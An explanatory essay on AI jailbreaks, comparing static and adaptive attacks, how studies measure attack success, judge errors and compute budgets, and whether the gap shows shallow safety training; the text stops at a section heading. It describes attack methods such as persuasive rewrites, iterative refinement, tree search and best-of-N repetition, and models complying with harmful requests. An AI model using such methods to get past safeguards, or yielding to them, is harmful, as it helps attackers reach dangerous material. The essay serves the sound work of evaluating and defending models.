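# What the gap between static and adaptive jailbreak success says about how hard alignment is

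## Jailbreaks, safety training and the two ways of testing them

A jailbreak is an input that gets an artificial intelligence (AI) model to do what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. *Jailbroken* (2023), an early systematic study, recounts that jailbreaks for ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, spread on social media from its release in 2022 and that developers soon updated their models against them. Researchers now test a model's resistance either with static tests, which use attacks fixed in advance, or with adaptive tests, which let the attacker, a person or a program, revise the attack based on the model's responses. Leading chatbots refuse nearly everything in many static tests, but adaptive attackers still succeed against them. AI safety researchers disagree about what this difference implies about alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what their developers intend.

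### How a model comes to refuse

A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, first learns by predicting what comes next in a very large body of text. This stage, pretraining, gives the model most of its abilities, including some that a malicious user would want. A later stage, post-training, shapes how the model uses them. In the best-known post-training technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare the model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they prefer more likely. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model itself to refuse harmful requests and behave as intended. Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar, in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, credit RLHF with making consumer chatbots possible. Earlier language models tended to repeat the offensive stereotypes in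 their training data, and Meta withdrew one of them, Galactica, within days of releasing it.

In safety training, developers used to teach a model either to help as fully as it could or to refuse outright, depending on whether policy allowed the request. OpenAI explains in its GPT-5 system card, which describes the model's tests and risks, that this made models brittle when users obscured the purpose of a question. It also worked poorly for biology and cybersecurity, where a detailed answer may be dangerous even when a general one is safe. The company therefore moved towards what it calls safe completions, which are answers that help as far as safety permits.

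Besides training the model, developers use safeguard classifiers to block harmful requests or answers. A safeguard classifier can be a separate program or a detector that reads the model's internal activity. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, presented its version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), explaining that models remained vulnerable despite extensive safety training. The company's later design, described in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, has two stages. A detector that needs little compute screens every exchange by reading the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes text. If an exchange looks suspicious, the system passes it to a stronger classifier that reads both the user's messages and the model's replies.

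A classifier can block harmless requests or let harmful ones through, and the developer chooses how to trade one error against the other. Anthropic set a wide "safety margin" in cybersecurity for its Claude Fable 5 model, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and some innocent questions are blocked. In biology, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a less capable model answers queries that trigger the safeguard, and the company had to rework the safeguard because this happened too often.

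Jailbreak results depend on which of these layers are in place, because attacking a model is different from attacking a product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model released in two forms with different levels of safeguards. A prompt could fail against one form and succeed against the other even though the underlying model is the same. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak tests on the model without the full set of production safeguards, which isolates the effect of training but understates how hard the product is to break.

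### What counts as a jailbreak

The study *Call Me a Jerk*, described by ZME Science, gives a harmless example of a jailbreak. Researchers asked models such as GPT-4o-mini to insult the user, which their developers had set them to decline. The researchers then sent the same request with one of seven persuasion techniques from social psychology, such as an appeal to authority, and compared the answers with those to a control prompt. If a model declines the plain request but grants the same request when persuasive wording is added, that wording is a jailbreak.

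Someone with a long and dangerous project needs a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across a wide range of harmful requests. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's work at the UK AI Security Institute, likens it to a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information over the many exchanges that a harmful process requires. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, count a jailbreak as universal when its attack success rate exceeds 75 per cent in at least one field of misuse, such as chemistry or cyberattack. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, that obtain a harmful answer.

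Companies and hackers sometimes use the word "jailbreak" differently. In June 2026 Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, posted screenshots of Fable 5 answering questions on sensitive topics. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that these did not demonstrate a jailbreak of its safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help. This narrower definition has some merit, but it includes a judgement about harm, which makes it awkward for comparing tests.

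Jailbreaks also differ from prompt injections, though many studies group the two together. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a jailbreak as a user going against the intent of the model's designer, and a prompt injection as an outsider trying to turn the system against the user, for example by hiding instructions in an email that the model will read.

Jailbreaking is a problem of adversarial robustness, which is how well a system keeps behaving correctly on inputs chosen to make it fail. Researchers have known since 2013 that slightly altering an image can make a classifier mislabel it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on detectors for Google's Gemini models, treats jailbreaking as the same unsolved problem in language models.

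### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack is fixed in advance, while an adaptive attack is one that a person or program revises according to how the target or its defences respond. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) explains that an attacker who reads the replies can learn where a defence holds and where it fails. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) calls the difference in success between the two kinds of attack against the same defence the "static-to-adaptive gap". A figure for this gap means little without the attack budget, meaning the queries, computing, money or expert time that the attacker may use.

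Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks as a loop. The attacker proposes some candidate prompts, scores the target's responses, selects the most promising prompts, and updates the method for producing the next batch. A program can run this loop with full access to the network's internals or with only the text of the replies. A person who tries a prompt, reads the refusal and thinks again is running it too, so Nasr and colleagues count human red-teaming (attacks by people whose job is to find weaknesses) as adaptive. Their standard comes from computer security, where a defender assumes that the enemy knows how the system works. It combines knowledge of the defence with feedback from the target, and an attacker may have one without the other, which makes some attacks hard to classify.

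A fixed multi-turn script is a series of messages written beforehand and sent in order, whatever the model answers. Timm and colleagues, who say "dynamic" where others say "adaptive", class it as static. That seems right even when a later message refers to the model's previous answer, because the attacker would have sent the same words after any reply. The attack becomes adaptive once the attacker chooses the next message based on the model's last answer, as the simulated attackers do in OpenAI's jailbreak evaluation for GPT-5.6.

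A one-shot rewrite by another language model is harder to classify. Someone gives the second model a request and sends the rephrased version to the target once, and the rewriting model never sees the target's reply. Timm and colleagues call this static too, because they define the other category by iterative search against the target, not by the use of a model. But the rewriting model may already have been trained to attack. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, learned by self-play, a form of training in which it discovers new attack strategies over many rounds, and in some of the company's prompt-injection tests it controls only a single message. If such an attacker had trained against the model under test, its one message would draw on what it had learned from that model's responses, and the label "static" would be misleading. It helps to ask whether any step in making the attack, including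 training, used the target's responses.

Whether a published attack that someone rewords by hand counts as static or adaptive depends on the definition. Timm and colleagues expect exact copies of public prompts to do worse, since providers patch the ones that circulate widely, so they write new versions that keep the underlying mechanism. If an adaptive attack must use feedback from the target, this rewording is static, because it relies only on general knowledge of how companies defend their models. Nasr and colleagues use a broader standard, under which an adaptive attacker modifies the strategy to counter a defence's design. By that standard, rewording a prompt to get around a particular known patch would be closer to adaptive. A person who sends the new version, meets a refusal and rewords it again has begun an adaptive attack, though one that takes little effort.

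Selection makes the distinction between static and adaptive testing even less clear. Timm and colleagues run large samples of fixed variants and record which succeed. The variants don't change, but an attacker who did the same and kept the successful ones would be using the target's responses to choose among them.

An attack can also go from adaptive to static over time. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company tested GPT-6 Astra by rerunning jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods and, separately, by carrying out new rounds of automated red-teaming. An attack developed by adapting to last year's model is static when a tester replays it against this year's. Whether an attack is adaptive therefore depends on the model it is used against, and can't be determined from the text of the prompt alone.

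### Trickery, harm and aims

Discussions of jailbreaks often treat three separate questions as one: whether someone can trick a model, whether the trick lets anyone do harm, and whether the model has the aims its developers intended.

Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks shows that a jailbreak can trick a model while adding little or nothing to the harm an attacker can do. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into a working attack, and how easily others could find it. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, the scoring stops there. The company gives the hypothetical case of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious then if no other tool could find the flaw. Today every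 scanner detects it, so the same behaviour would score zero. OpenAI makes a related point in the GPT-5.6 card, which says that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps and that an attacker who completes one may still fail at the next.

A system can also cause harm without having harmful aims of its own. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) sort risks by who has the bad intent. In misuse, a person uses the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the system itself knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that reducing misalignment can increase the risk of misuse, since a powerful system that reliably pursued human goals would be more useful to people with bad goals.

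Jailbreaks are hard to classify as either misuse or misalignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung say that a system is aligned, as a first approximation, if it tries to do what its "designers/users" want. In a jailbreak the designer and the user want opposite things, and a model that complies does what the user wants. Shah and colleagues allow that a single case can belong to both categories, and they interpret "knowingly" very broadly. If a jailbroken model in some sense recognises that a request is harmful and answers anyway, this could be called misuse by the user or misalignment in the model. A comment on *Eliciting bad contexts*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, suggests that calling it misalignment might be premature, because there may always be some input that draws out a bad answer, even from a model that is "not misbehaving" in any sense that matters. In practice, developers tend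 to treat jailbreak robustness and alignment separately. OpenAI's overview of Astra lists them as different findings, and *Position* (2026) argues that controlling a model's capabilities should be a separate goal from alignment.

### The two readings

On the progress reading, the fall in static jailbreak success is a real gain, and the remaining weakness is a robustness problem of limited importance for misuse. Safety training can protect ordinary users and hold off casual troublemakers. Narayanan and colleagues call its defeat by skilled and well-resourced adversaries "irrelevant", because such people can train their own models or pay someone to remove the refusals from an openly available one. Defending against them requires other measures, such as hardening the software and platforms they would attack. Many who take this view also deny that a jailbreak reveals bad aims in the model. Quintin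 Pope and Nora Belrose, in the essay that Byrnes (2023) discusses in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, hold that a jailbreak is itself a method of controlling an AI, since the model is following the user's steering, which came after the developer's.

On the shallow-patch reading, the continued success of adaptive attacks shows that safety training covers known cases without changing what the model has learned to aim at. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, a LessWrong post, argues that the model probably understands the rule against helping people do serious harm, but learned only a set of narrow proxies that produce refusals on inputs like those it trained on. Each patch covers more inputs, and the next attack uses ones that are still uncovered. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, a memo from the Machine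 Intelligence Research Institute, argues that the difficulty arises because automated processes grow these systems and nobody designs their behaviour line by line, so engineers can only fix local problems by trial and error. Someone who holds this reading can accept that static success has fallen a long way, since patching known cases would have that effect, and would rely on adaptive tests for evidence of whether the model's aims have changed.

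The disagreement bears on how hard alignment is because refusal looks like an easy case of it. The LessWrong post lists the reasons: the rule is simple, examples of it fill the training data, no human rater rewards a nerve-agent recipe, and companies have strong commercial motives to get it right. The post argues against alignment by default, the optimistic view that capable systems will pick up human values more or less naturally from what people have written. If years of effort have failed to instil this one rule, then instilling subtler aims in systems whose work people can no longer check should look harder still. Those who hold the progress reading reject the premise that the effort has failed, because an input found by searching for failures is, in their view, poor evidence about what the model does when nobody is searching. Practical conclusions depend on this disagreement, since Narayanan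 and colleagues report, and reject, an argument for pausing AI development based on the failures of safety training.

The LessWrong post concedes that closing the gap would be evidence for the optimists' view, but only weak evidence, because success after many years of trial and error is different from easy success. The strength of the evidence would also depend on how developers closed the gap. If they used a safeguard classifier, malicious users would find the product harder to exploit, but the model behind the classifier might have the same aims as before.

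## How large the gap is and what the numbers measure

Measuring the gap cleanly requires running static and adaptive attacks on the same models, with the same requests and judges. A study of three Anthropic models comes close to this.

### Static and adaptive attacks on the same models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, ranging from harassment and fraud to malware and child safety. The attacker was an uncensored open-weight model. It had access only to the text that each target returned, and no human expert helped it.

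The study used four families of attack. Static templates hide a request in a fixed format, such as an encoding or a role-play frame. One-shot persuasion rewrites the request once, using techniques people use to persuade each other. In iterative refinement, the attacker reads the target's refusal, rewrites the prompt and tries again. Tree search does the same with several prompts at a time and continues with only the promising ones.

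A scoring model flagged apparent successes while the attacks ran. Five judge models from five companies then assessed each flagged answer, and Franco counted a jailbreak only if at least four rated the answer harmful. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded by this standard.

| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static templates | 0.17% (80 of 46,956) | 0.04% (17 of 46,956) | not run |
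| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% (235 of 7,826) | 0.42% (33 of 7,826) | 7.63% (597 of 7,826) |
| Iterative refinement | 7.66% (333 of 4,346) | 4.70% (177 of 3,766) | not run |
| Tree search | 8.52% (667 of 7,826) | 5.02% (393 of 7,826) | 8.75% (685 of 7,826) |

The iterative-refinement row is the least reliable, because neither campaign covered all the requests and a software fault stopped the one against Fable 5 about halfway through. Tree search had a higher success rate than static templates, by 8.35 percentage points against Opus 4.8 and 4.98 points against Fable 5. The gap looks much larger as a ratio, since tree search succeeded about 50 times as often per attempt against Opus 4.8 and nearly 140 times as often against Fable 5.

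Those ratios exaggerate the gap because the two methods count attempts differently. A static template attempt is one disguised message, and each request was tried with six templates. A tree search attempt is a whole search, which can send the target many prompts. Counting the requests broken is a fairer comparison. If all 80 template successes against Opus 4.8 fell on different requests, templates broke 1.02 per cent of requests and tree search broke 8.52 per cent, about eight times as many. Against Fable 5, templates broke at most 0.22 per cent. Counting by request greatly reduces the ratios but hardly changes the gap in percentage points.

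All these rates are probably too low for the models on their own, because the five judges saw only the answers that the scoring model flagged. The rates may be too high for the deployed products, because Franco did not model the filters and monitoring that companies add. Fable 5's rate under tree search is lower partly because it often returned no answer.

In 2024, *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* reported a 100 per cent success rate on GPT-4o, several Llama models and all the Claude models, with GPT-4 as the judge. The difference between that and Franco's 5 to 9 per cent doesn't measure a trend, because the attacks and the judging differed. The 2024 attackers tailored their methods to each model's weaknesses and, when they could see a model's next-word probabilities, used them to guide the search. Franco's attacker had only text to work with, and its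 successes had to satisfy four judges.

Attacks tailored to a particular defence can still do much better than general-purpose ones. In October 2025 researchers tuned their attacks to 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had reported near-zero attack success, and got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. Franco ran standard methods with fixed settings, so a determined attacker might do better than the tree-search figures.

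Static attacks don't always have near-zero success rates either. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models with fixed, single-message attacks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08 per cent for plain requests to 18.65 per cent under attack, and role-play and template attacks drew unsafe responses 35.7 per cent of the time. The three smaller models became much less safe under attack, but three of the five large ones gave fewer unsafe responses to disguised requests than to plain ones. Those three may have recognised the disguise as a jailbreak or failed to understand the request inside it, but we can't tell which from the benchmark.

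### One persuasive message, with no feedback

One-shot persuasion makes it hard to give a single figure for the gap. It succeeded in 7.63 per cent of attempts against Fable 5.1, about one percentage point less than tree search, even though the attacker sent a single message and learned nothing from the target. Against the previous version, Fable 5, it succeeded in 0.42 per cent of attempts.

Persuasion counts as static because no step in making these messages used the target's responses. Under that classification, the gap is 1.1 points for Fable 5.1, 4.6 for Fable 5 and 5.5 for Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 has the smallest gap, and it is also the model these attacks broke most often. The gap narrows when adaptive attacks fail more often, which is what developers want, but it also narrows when static attacks succeed more often, so any report of the gap should include both success rates.

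Franco never ran the static templates against Fable 5.1, so there is a gap to report for that model only if persuasion counts as static. Franco counts persuasion as adaptive, and calculates that adaptive attacks produced 94 per cent of confirmed jailbreaks against Opus 4.8. Iterative refinement and tree search alone produced 76 per cent.

The rise in persuasion success from 0.42 to 7.63 per cent may be partly due to a change of attacker. Fable 5.1 came out some months after the first round of tests, and by then Franco had switched to a newer attacker model. Franco doubts that this explains the result, because a stronger attacker should help every kind of attack about equally. Persuasion success rose about 18-fold, while tree-search success less than doubled overall and fell on child-safety requests. But a better attacker could still help persuasion more than search, because a one-shot attack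 depends entirely on how well its only message is written, whereas a search can recover from a bad start. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco has not done this. Franco stands by the direction of the difference but does not vouch for its size.

### Feedback and repetition

An adaptive attacker gets more tries than someone who sends one fixed message, and also knows what happened on the earlier tries. To measure how much each advantage contributes, an experiment has to keep the number of tries the same but withhold the results of earlier ones.

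Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) did this as part of *Adaptive Adversaries*, a larger benchmark study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. Each of their 21 scenarios gives a model a job, such as answering support tickets or deciding whether to accept a paper, and lets the attacker write some of the text the model has to read. The attacker wins if the model's output breaks a stated rule, for example by revealing a code it was supposed to keep secret. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in a total of 945 contests. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could look back over all the earlier ones, while the defender started each round with no memory of them.

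In the first round, the attackers won none of their 315 contests against Opus 4.6, none of 315 against GPT-5.4 and three of 315 (1 per cent) against Gemini. By the fifteenth round they had won 7.9, 9.5 and 16.8 per cent respectively. (In the conference abstract, Jain and colleagues had put the range at 8.3 to 19.0 per cent.) Across all three defenders, the success rate was 0.3 per cent after one round, 3.7 after three, 5.1 after five, 9.0 after ten and 11.4 after fifteen, and it was still rising when the contests ended.

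Franco concluded that further steps gain the attacker little, because about half of the tree-search successes against the two Fable models came at the first step. But that search stopped after three steps, so it could not have found successes as late as those Jain and colleagues saw between rounds five and fifteen.

The experiment that separates the effects of feedback and repetition used three of the scenarios and allowed every attacker 15 attempts. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while those who could see neither won none of 36. With so few contests, the true rate for attackers without feedback could still be as high as 9.6 per cent, but the difference is far too large to put down to chance. In these scenarios, at least, extra attempts did little to help attackers who couldn't learn from them.

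The benchmark is better evidence about feedback than about the size of the gap. Jain and colleagues revised the scenarios during development to favour tasks in which attacks succeed over several rounds, which probably helps explain why so few succeed in the first. Most of the scenarios also test prompt injection or the leaking of private data, where the harmful instruction or the secret is part of the task, so the attacker faces a different obstacle from somebody asking a chatbot for help with a weapon.

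The defender's memory also matters. In another experiment, attackers using the same instructions won 57.4 per cent of contests when the defender started afresh each time and 31.5 per cent when it could see the earlier rounds. A person who opens a new chat after every refusal has the advantage of facing a defender with no memory, and a company can counter this only by connecting the separate chats.

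Jain and colleagues also turned their adaptive attacks into static ones by replaying the exact messages from 62 successful contests. The replays worked in 67.2 per cent of trials against the model that had originally given way, but in only 11.8 per cent against the other two models. An attack developed through feedback is thus largely fitted to one model, though there were exceptions, such as the messages that had beaten GPT-5.4, which usually beat Gemini too. Public collections of jailbreaks consist mostly of prompts developed against other or older models, so some of the static-to-adaptive gap must reflect this poor fit, even before a developer has patched anything.

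### How success grows with the number of tries

Repetition can be powerful even without feedback, because a model's answers vary from one try to the next. Suppose that every try at a request has the same chance p of succeeding and that the tries are independent. The chance that n tries all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

For p = 0.04 per cent, the template success rate against Fable 5, this gives about 4 per cent after 100 tries, 33 per cent after 1,000 and 98 per cent after 10,000. A model could look almost perfect in a static test, yet someone with a simple script could still jailbreak it nearly every time, given enough tries.

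However, 0.04 per cent is an average over thousands of requests, and the formula holds only if all of them are equally vulnerable. If 0.04 per cent of requests always succeed and the rest never do, the average is the same, but repeating the requests produces no new successes. The table shows the share of requests that have succeeded at least once in these two cases and in one between them.

| Tries per request | All requests equally vulnerable | 4% of requests succeed on 1% of tries, the rest never | 0.04% of requests always succeed, the rest never |
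|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| 100 | 3.9% | 2.5% | 0.04% |
| 1,000 | 33% | 4.0% | 0.04% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 4.0% | 0.04% |

The two outer columns show the limits for independent tries with an average success rate of 0.04 per cent. Each further increase in p adds less to the chance of success within n tries, so concentrating the same average vulnerability in fewer requests always lowers the total. Franco's data cannot show where Fable 5 lies between the limits, because the study tried each template only once on each request. They do show that requests differ a lot in vulnerability. With persuasion and tree search pooled, 45.6 per cent of attempts in the psychological manipulation subcategory succeeded against Fable 5.1, compared with only about 1 per cent in cybersecurity.

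Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this variation to forecast how success grows with more tries. They assume that the chance of success per try varies across requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Under this assumption, the share of requests still unbroken after n tries shrinks in proportion to n^(−α) when n is large. If many requests have a chance close to zero, α is small and the success rate grows slowly. From 100 tries per request, their method predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline.

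The exponent differs between attacks, so an attack that does better than another on one try may do worse over many. Feng and colleagues found that, with GPT-4.1-mini, simple random changes to the text of a request did worse on a single try than prompts from a model trained to write jailbreaks, but had overtaken those prompts by 15 tries.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) reports the longest runs, with up to 10,000 randomly altered tries at each of 400 harmful prompts on open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The results lie between the two extremes. Prompts varied widely in difficulty, and success did not follow a fixed power law of the kind that Feng and colleagues assume. By one judge's labels, doubling the tries from two to four succeeded on only about 7 per cent of the prompts that had failed until then, while a doubling at several hundred tries succeeded on about three-quarters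 of those remaining.

Under stricter labels, up to 43 of the 400 prompts never produced a harmful answer in 10,000 tries. The stricter judge counted about 0.3 per cent of single answers as harmful. If every prompt had been equally vulnerable at that rate, practically all of them would have succeeded within 10,000 tries. The remaining prompts might still succeed with more tries. For one of the models, Biroli's fitted curve predicts that the hardest prompt would succeed after about 20,000 tries, but this is an extrapolation.

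These results don't transfer directly to a commercial chatbot. Biroli adjusted the strength of the random changes until 1 to 5 per cent of tries succeeded, far above 0.04 per cent. Most of the experiments also added noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, which only someone with a copy of the model can do. The results make both the fully uniform case and the all-or-nothing case look implausible, but they don't show how quickly repeated tries would succeed against a model like Fable 5.

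Repeating a harmful request can get an older model to comply even without a jailbreak. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests in their original wording to Meta's Llama 2-7B. None succeeded when the model answered each request once, but half succeeded at least once when it answered each request 100 times, according to a language-model judge. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, sent the same model 160 plain requests 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers unusually random, and 83 per cent succeeded at least once. In an earlier comparison, the best of 17 elaborate jailbreaks reached 88 per cent with about as many tries, though with a different judge.

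Many comparisons give the adaptive attacker dozens of tries and the static attacker one, so some of the gap comes from the extra tries alone. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone who counts the best of many tries first show that the attack beats plain repetition with the same number of tries. Few gap figures meet that standard. The 36-contest experiment by Jain and colleagues does, and the gap remained in that experiment.

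### What counts as a success

A judge's mistakes affect these rates in a way that simple algebra can describe. Say that a share α of answers is truly harmful, and that the judge catches a share t of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones. The rate it reports will be, on average,

tα + f(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that a comparison can be unfair even when the judge is equally accurate on both systems. In their example, two equally unsafe systems each have a true rate of 50 per cent, and the judge is right 80 per cent of the time on both. The measured rates are still 60 per cent and 46 per cent, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system's answers.

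When an attack rarely succeeds, most of its reported successes can be false alarms. A judge that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless answers will report a success rate of about 1 per cent for a static attack that truly succeeds in 0.04 per cent of attempts. Franco's figure of 0.04 per cent therefore shows that the panel raised hardly any false alarms on those answers, but it is much weaker evidence of how many harmful answers the panel and the scoring model missed.

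False alarms also accumulate over repeated tries, by the same formula as real successes. If a judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless answers, an attacker who collects 100 harmless answers to a request has a 63 per cent chance of an apparent success. Adaptive attacks usually produce more answers per request than static ones, so false alarms make the gap look wider than it is. If an attack uses a scoring model to guide its search, the search will also favour prompts whose answers the scoring model wrongly marks as harmful.

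In Franco's test of iterative refinement against Opus 4.8, the panel confirmed only 15.5 per cent of the answers that the scoring model flagged. The success rate was 7.66 per cent of attempts by the panel's count, but would have been reported as about 49 per cent if Franco had relied on the scoring model alone.

The measured success rate also depends on how many of the panel's five judges must call an answer harmful. For tree search and persuasion combined, requiring at least one judge gives a success rate of 10.39 per cent of attempts for Opus 4.8, 4.45 per cent for Fable 5 and 9.91 per cent for Fable 5.1. Requiring all five gives 1.37, 0.82 and 4.11 per cent. Fable 5 is the hardest to break at every threshold, but Opus 4.8 has a higher rate than Fable 5.1 when one judge is enough and a lower rate when all five must agree. Much of the difference between thresholds comes from one strict judge,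 Gemini 3.8 Flash, which called only a fifth of the flagged cases harmful, while each of the other four called more than half of them harmful.

The crudest way to judge a jailbreak is to count every answer without a refusal phrase as a success. Nguyen and colleagues compared this method with better ones for eight attacks on three open models. One attack translates requests into languages that are rare in training data. The phrase check counted it as successful for 96.0 per cent of requests, while a language model that assessed whether the answers were specific and convincing counted 2.7 per cent. The researchers read 50 of the answers and found that 31 were the request itself, translated back into English.

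A phrase check can also err in the other direction, scoring a successful jailbreak as a refusal if it covers only the opening of the answer. Franco read a sample of confirmed jailbreaks of Fable 5.1 and found that about a fifth began with refusing, defensive or educational language and then supplied what the user wanted. One answer declined to help with emotional abuse but then listed the tactics as things "to recognise".

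Which judge is more lenient can depend on the attack. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, the translation attack had a success rate of 62.7 per cent under a classifier trained on human preferences, far higher than under the language-model judge. For an attack that hides the request in a layered story, the rate was zero under the classifier and 37.3 per cent under the language-model judge.

Human checks suggest that some automated judges are very inaccurate. In a blind audit by Biroli, people agreed with 14 per cent of the harmful labels from one widely available judge and with 79 per cent of those from another. The first judge had labelled 4.4 per cent of the answers harmful, and the second 0.3 per cent of the same answers. For the same model and attack, a study using the first judge would therefore have found many times more jailbreaks than one using the second.

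The MLCommons benchmark has a similar problem. When Maple and colleagues tested its automated evaluator on answers that people had labelled, it rated 16.4 per cent of the harmful answers as safe and flagged 37.9 per cent of the harmless ones as unsafe. At those error rates, it would report at least 37.9 per cent unsafe responses even for a perfectly safe model. Yet it reported only 18.65 per cent under attack, so its error rate on the benchmark must have been lower, by an unknown amount. Maple and colleagues advise against treating the absolute rates as precise, and the 7.57-point increase under attack is small compared with errors of this size.

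Even a perfect judge can't correct for requests that aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the "harmful" requests in one widely used comparison included some for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, they considered only one a clear violation. Answering such requests raises a model's measured attack success rate even though the model has done nothing wrong.

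### What an attack costs

Papers usually report attack budgets as a number of tries, which treats all tries as equal. Nguyen and colleagues show how much this count can change a comparison. Against the open model Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request in several parallel searches succeeded for 64 per cent of requests, and the story attack, with one answer per request, succeeded for 32 per cent. They then gave the story attack five answers per request and cut the rewriting attack to a single search of up to five rounds. The story attack's success rate rose to 66 per cent and the rewriting attack's fell to 16 per cent. Because they changed both the number of tries and the number of searches, the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

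*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) proposes measuring the attack budget in compute. In its example, someone asks two models for a defamatory article. One writes it at once, and the other refuses nine times and gives in on the tenth. With a limit of ten tries, both have an attack success rate of 100 per cent, although the second took ten times the effort.

Their method adds up the arithmetic operations that an attack needs, including those of the target model, any model that writes the prompts, and the judge. It then plots the share of requests broken against the average computing spent per request. The summary figure is the computing at which the attack has broken half of the requests. If it never breaks half within the allowed tries, the figure is infinite. Computer security has long used a similar idea, the work factor, which measures the effort needed to break a system.

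Attacks with similar success rates needed very different amounts of computing. Against a version of the open model Tulu 3 that had had no safety training, three attacks all reached 100 per cent success within ten tries. An attack that uses the model's gradients to choose its text needed more than six times as much computing as randomly chosen templates to succeed on half of the requests. As the Qwen2.5 model increased in size from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the templates' success rate fell only from 99 to 94 per cent of requests, but the computing they needed to succeed on half of them nearly tripled. For the gradient attack, the computing needed rose 20-fold.

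Part of that 20-fold rise comes from the larger model's size rather than better resistance. Each step of the gradient attack runs the target model many times, and a model about 15 times larger takes about 15 times as much computing to run. The larger model probably required only slightly more steps. An attacker who holds a copy of the model still has to do the extra computing, so the measure is accurate about how much computing an attack takes, but a developer could misread the rise as a success for safety training.

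The Qwen models also show why a comparison at one computing budget can mislead. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training. The ordinary version resisted iterative refinement better at small budgets, but the safety-trained version did better at larger ones. After ten tries, the attack had succeeded on 98 per cent of requests to the ordinary version and 75 per cent of requests to the safety-trained one. The extra training seems to have made the model more vulnerable to the gradient attack, whose success rate rose from 36 to 67 per cent. They think this happened because the training used attacks in ordinary language, while the gradient attack produces strings of text unlike anything in that training.

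Several of these small models do not show the usual gap between static and adaptive attacks. Against the final version of Tulu 3, random templates succeeded on 90 per cent of requests within ten tries, while iterative refinement, which adapts to the model's replies and takes more resources, succeeded on 79 per cent. An attacker has no reason to adapt while old templates still work. Together with Franco's results for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, this suggests that a large gap appears only after a developer has dealt with the familiar static attacks, and that a weak model may have a small gap or none.

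Computation is still an incomplete measure of effort. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested only small open models, and their count leaves out a human attacker's skill and time. Someone attacking a commercial chatbot pays the company's price per word rather than paying directly for computation, and may lose their account after too many suspicious requests. Attacks on the best-defended products may be limited by expert time, which counts of operations or attempts don't measure.

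## The case that falling success rates are real progress

The case for progress rests on three claims: known attacks fail far more often than they used to, the improvement extends to attacks that developers had not seen, and it comes from better behaviour by the model, not only from filters that block its output. Someone worried only about misuse doesn't need the third claim, because a poisoner gets no recipe whether the model refuses or a filter blocks the answer. An optimist about alignment does need it, because adding a filter doesn't change the model.

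### Known attacks

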